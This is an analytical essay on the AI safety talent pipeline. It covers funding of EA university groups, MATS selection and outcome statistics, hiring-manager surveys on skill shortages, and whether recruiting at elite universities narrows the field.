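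Some of the article's criticism concerned the range of opinion in these groups. Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, thought the movement had drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist mortgage algorithms. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course on human extinction, worried that students relied on online forums instead of academic experts. Mukobi had written that his group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because he feared for its reputation. A group that avoids these professors may hear little disagreement from experts, even if it recruits from every department.

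A Washington Post article reported almost half a billion dollars of spending on a "pipeline of talent". Open Philanthropy replied in the comments on Lizka's EA Forum post, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. It said this figure was roughly everything it had spent on AI in eight years, including its work on EA and existential risk, and that less than 5% had gone to student activities, which is under $25 million. One $80,000 grant was for a student who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, but most grants were much smaller. An American organiser had shared a typical group budget of about $7,500, mainly for food, books and an annual retreat.

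Both accounts are believable because Tiku reported the maximum and Open Philanthropy described what was typical. Neither shows how the money was divided among universities. Of the five universities Tiku named as having new groups, Harvard, MIT and Columbia were focus universities, but Georgia Tech and New York University were not. The $1.17 million for Harvard and MIT came after her article and is far above the typical budget, even when split between two groups and spread over several years.

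The stipends featured prominently in the article have since closed to new undergraduate organisers. The movement has also drawn similar criticism in Washington. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

### Winning a place on a selective programme

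MATS is one of the main programmes for people who want to do AI safety research. It lasts 12 weeks, has offices in Berkeley and London, and gives participants an experienced mentor, funding and housing. In May, MATS (2026) analysed its selection process in an unsigned working document. About 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme, and about 120 of them, or roughly one in 18, received offers.

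Contacts seem to help at this stage. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. The gap is partly because people whom MATS rejected early often never submitted references. When everyone without a reference is excluded, mentors still ranked only about 8.9% of the other applicants.

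A retreat with ten visiting researchers is a good place to meet someone who might later write such a reference. But stronger applicants may also get these references more easily, in which case the references reflect their ability rather than cause their success. About three-quarters of the applicants whom mentors ranked had no such reference.

Previous experience of AI safety also counts. For MATS's largest technical track, research skills make up half of the total score, but MATS reduces that half if the applicant's experience is less relevant to the chosen mentors' work. Someone who scores 80 out of 100 for research skills would get 40 points towards the total with directly relevant experience and 24 with distantly related experience. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also favours students whose group has already helped them find an AI safety project.

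According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS also asks applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scores how closely their order matches its own. The May analysis called this a cheap and effective screen, but suggested that asking applicants to tick the courses and programmes they had completed was of little use. A student who has discussed AI risk every week has an advantage in the ranking exercise, while an experienced engineer with a well-founded but different view could lose points.

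MATS can't predict very well which applicants will succeed. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, who were therefore fairly similar, so the test may still help to identify weak applicants. Among strong applicants, though, small advantages such as a familiar referee could easily decide who gets a place.

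### From a programme to a job

According to MATS's own figure in *Apply to MATS 9.0*, 80% of those who finished MATS before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. Many of them would have found such work anyway, since MATS chooses people who are already promising.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed former participants about how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together, and one person may have given several of them. The survey was voluntary, and successful people were probably more likely to respond.

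Familiarity with the community also helps with employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test candidates' values actually tested whether they had attended the right events, joined known programmes and learned the vocabulary. Students in active campus groups gain this familiarity without trying.

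Policy jobs may reward a famous university more directly. The large American study of elite colleges found that attending one almost triples a student's chance of working at a prestigious firm. Congressional offices and think tanks may favor their graduates too, but this is a guess, because the study did not cover AI policy fellowships.

### Whether the field became narrower

The simplest test would be to check where participants in these programmes studied, but MATS's published breakdowns are mostly by degree. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35% over five rounds, although the accompanying text says it rose. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of that winter's 63 participants were still studying. The other 52% had left university, but many of them may have joined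 a group there.

The closest available evidence is Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which 44% of respondents had a first degree from one of the world's top 15 universities. That share is high, but it should be compared with the share in AI research, which is also concentrated in a few universities. An AI safety organisation that ignored EA and hired only from the leading machine-learning departments would also employ many Stanford and MIT graduates. *The elite undergraduate backgrounds of U.S. faculty* (Spoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a small share of universities trained most American professors across all subjects.

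As a rough comparison, 28% of recent Turing Award winners earned their first degree at a top-ten American university, Oxford or Cambridge. The people Open Philanthropy surveyed therefore look more concentrated at elite universities than the most successful computer scientists. This is only weak evidence that the strategy narrows who enters AI safety, because the award winners are few and mostly studied decades earlier, the two figures use different lists of universities, and the survey included people in biosecurity and EA community building. A fair test would compare MATS participants with authors at machine-learning conferences or staff at AI companies who graduated in the same years.

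Even if the field is more concentrated than machine learning, CEA's strategy may not be the cause. The alumni cited in the Boston document attended Harvard and MIT before those universities had the organising support Gil wanted. Redwood and Open Philanthropy already employed MIT graduates in 2022.

New recruits may also take someone else's place. When only a few dozen people worked in the field, another researcher from Harvard probably made it larger without keeping anyone out. By 2026, MATS was turning away more than 2,000 applicants in a single round. If a group at MIT recruits a strong applicant now, that person usually replaces another applicant, and the field gains only the difference in quality between them. That difference may often be small, because MATS is poor at predicting who will do well. Unless programmes and employers can take on more people, extra outreach at elite universities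 is therefore more likely than it was in 2017 to narrow the range of people who enter the field.

### Other ways in

Many people enter AI safety without the help of an elite campus. In the 2023 survey, six writers, including Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, received 101 mentions in total, compared with 82 for university groups, though some respondents probably named more than one writer. Anyone with access to the internet or a library can read these writers' work.

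Students anywhere can also take online courses. *AI safety university groups* advises students who are too busy to run a group to advertise an online AI safety course to their university's computer science students, since advertising it might take only a couple of hours. Few people in the 2023 survey named such a course among their main influences, but the courses were fairly new, and people who took one early on may have given more credit to what they did next.

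Ryan, who now helps to run MATS, shows how an online course can lead to a job. He co-organised the EA group at the University of Queensland while studying for a physics PhD, and took the first edition of the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Two research organisations turned him down before he joined an early MATS programme. But he also attended a workshop in Berkeley, one of the field's main centres, where he met many of his future colleagues. Berkeley is much harder to reach for people who can't get a visa or afford the trip.

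Remote mentoring could partly solve this problem. Kairos runs SPAR, where participants do AI safety research with an online mentor. One EA Forum user recommended it to people rejected from more competitive programmes. Another replied that SPAR was no longer much easier to get into, although its latest round had over 80 projects. Kairos also supports AI safety groups, including some at universities outside CEA's pilot. This support began partly at CEA, where the Groups Team set up and then spun out an organisation to help such groups, according to its post *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024).

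People who come from industry bring more experience but face other obstacles. The 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for 15 years on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and three found it hard to judge qualifications from outside the field. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so the sample may overrepresent people with frustrating experiences. Still, if employers judge outsiders partly by their familiarity with the community, recruiting at more universities will not be enough to widen the field.

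### The skills employers lack

In 2022, Gil quoted an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who thought AI safety was short of "extremely talented researchers and research engineers". Recruiting at MIT was a reasonable response. The shortages that employers reported three years later were different. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported on a survey of 38 people who ran leading organisations. They had most difficulty finding four kinds of people:

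- good chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI

New graduates of elite universities do not obviously fill these gaps. A chief of staff needs organisational experience that few 22-year-olds have. Respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, which makes it easier to get, and a famous degree may help with a first job in government. Outside technical research, several respondents thought a short course could teach a talented person enough about AI safety. That is a reason to recruit people who already have the scarce skill rather than persuade students to acquire it.

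The last two shortages are also a reason to look at more countries. Many students at Harvard or Oxford speak Mandarin or hold a European passport, but CEA's pilot includes no university in Asia or continental Europe. A group in Zurich or Singapore might find such people more easily, although the survey does not show how many jobs require them.

*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a 2025 EA Forum post, blamed the programmes more than the universities. It counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. People who might be excellent managers or campaigners therefore have to compete as researchers first, and some give up. The author had spent about 30 hours on the subject and was only moderately confident of this.

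A reader with a lot of hiring experience disagreed with part of this. The reader would choose a former MATS participant over a manager with an MBA to lead a technical team, because a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager can rarely learn enough of the technical side. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. If they are right, technical students from MIT could eventually fill some of the management jobs. But the reader had hired at least four people who looked less committed to EA than either of the two candidates, and admitted that a recruiter less able to spot their strengths might have rejected two or three of them.

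Some organisations have begun to train people for work other than research. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, created a governance version for people who don't plan to do research. Nine months after the post, a reader noted that MATS had added a track for people who want to build up the field, but thought it was too early to judge the results.
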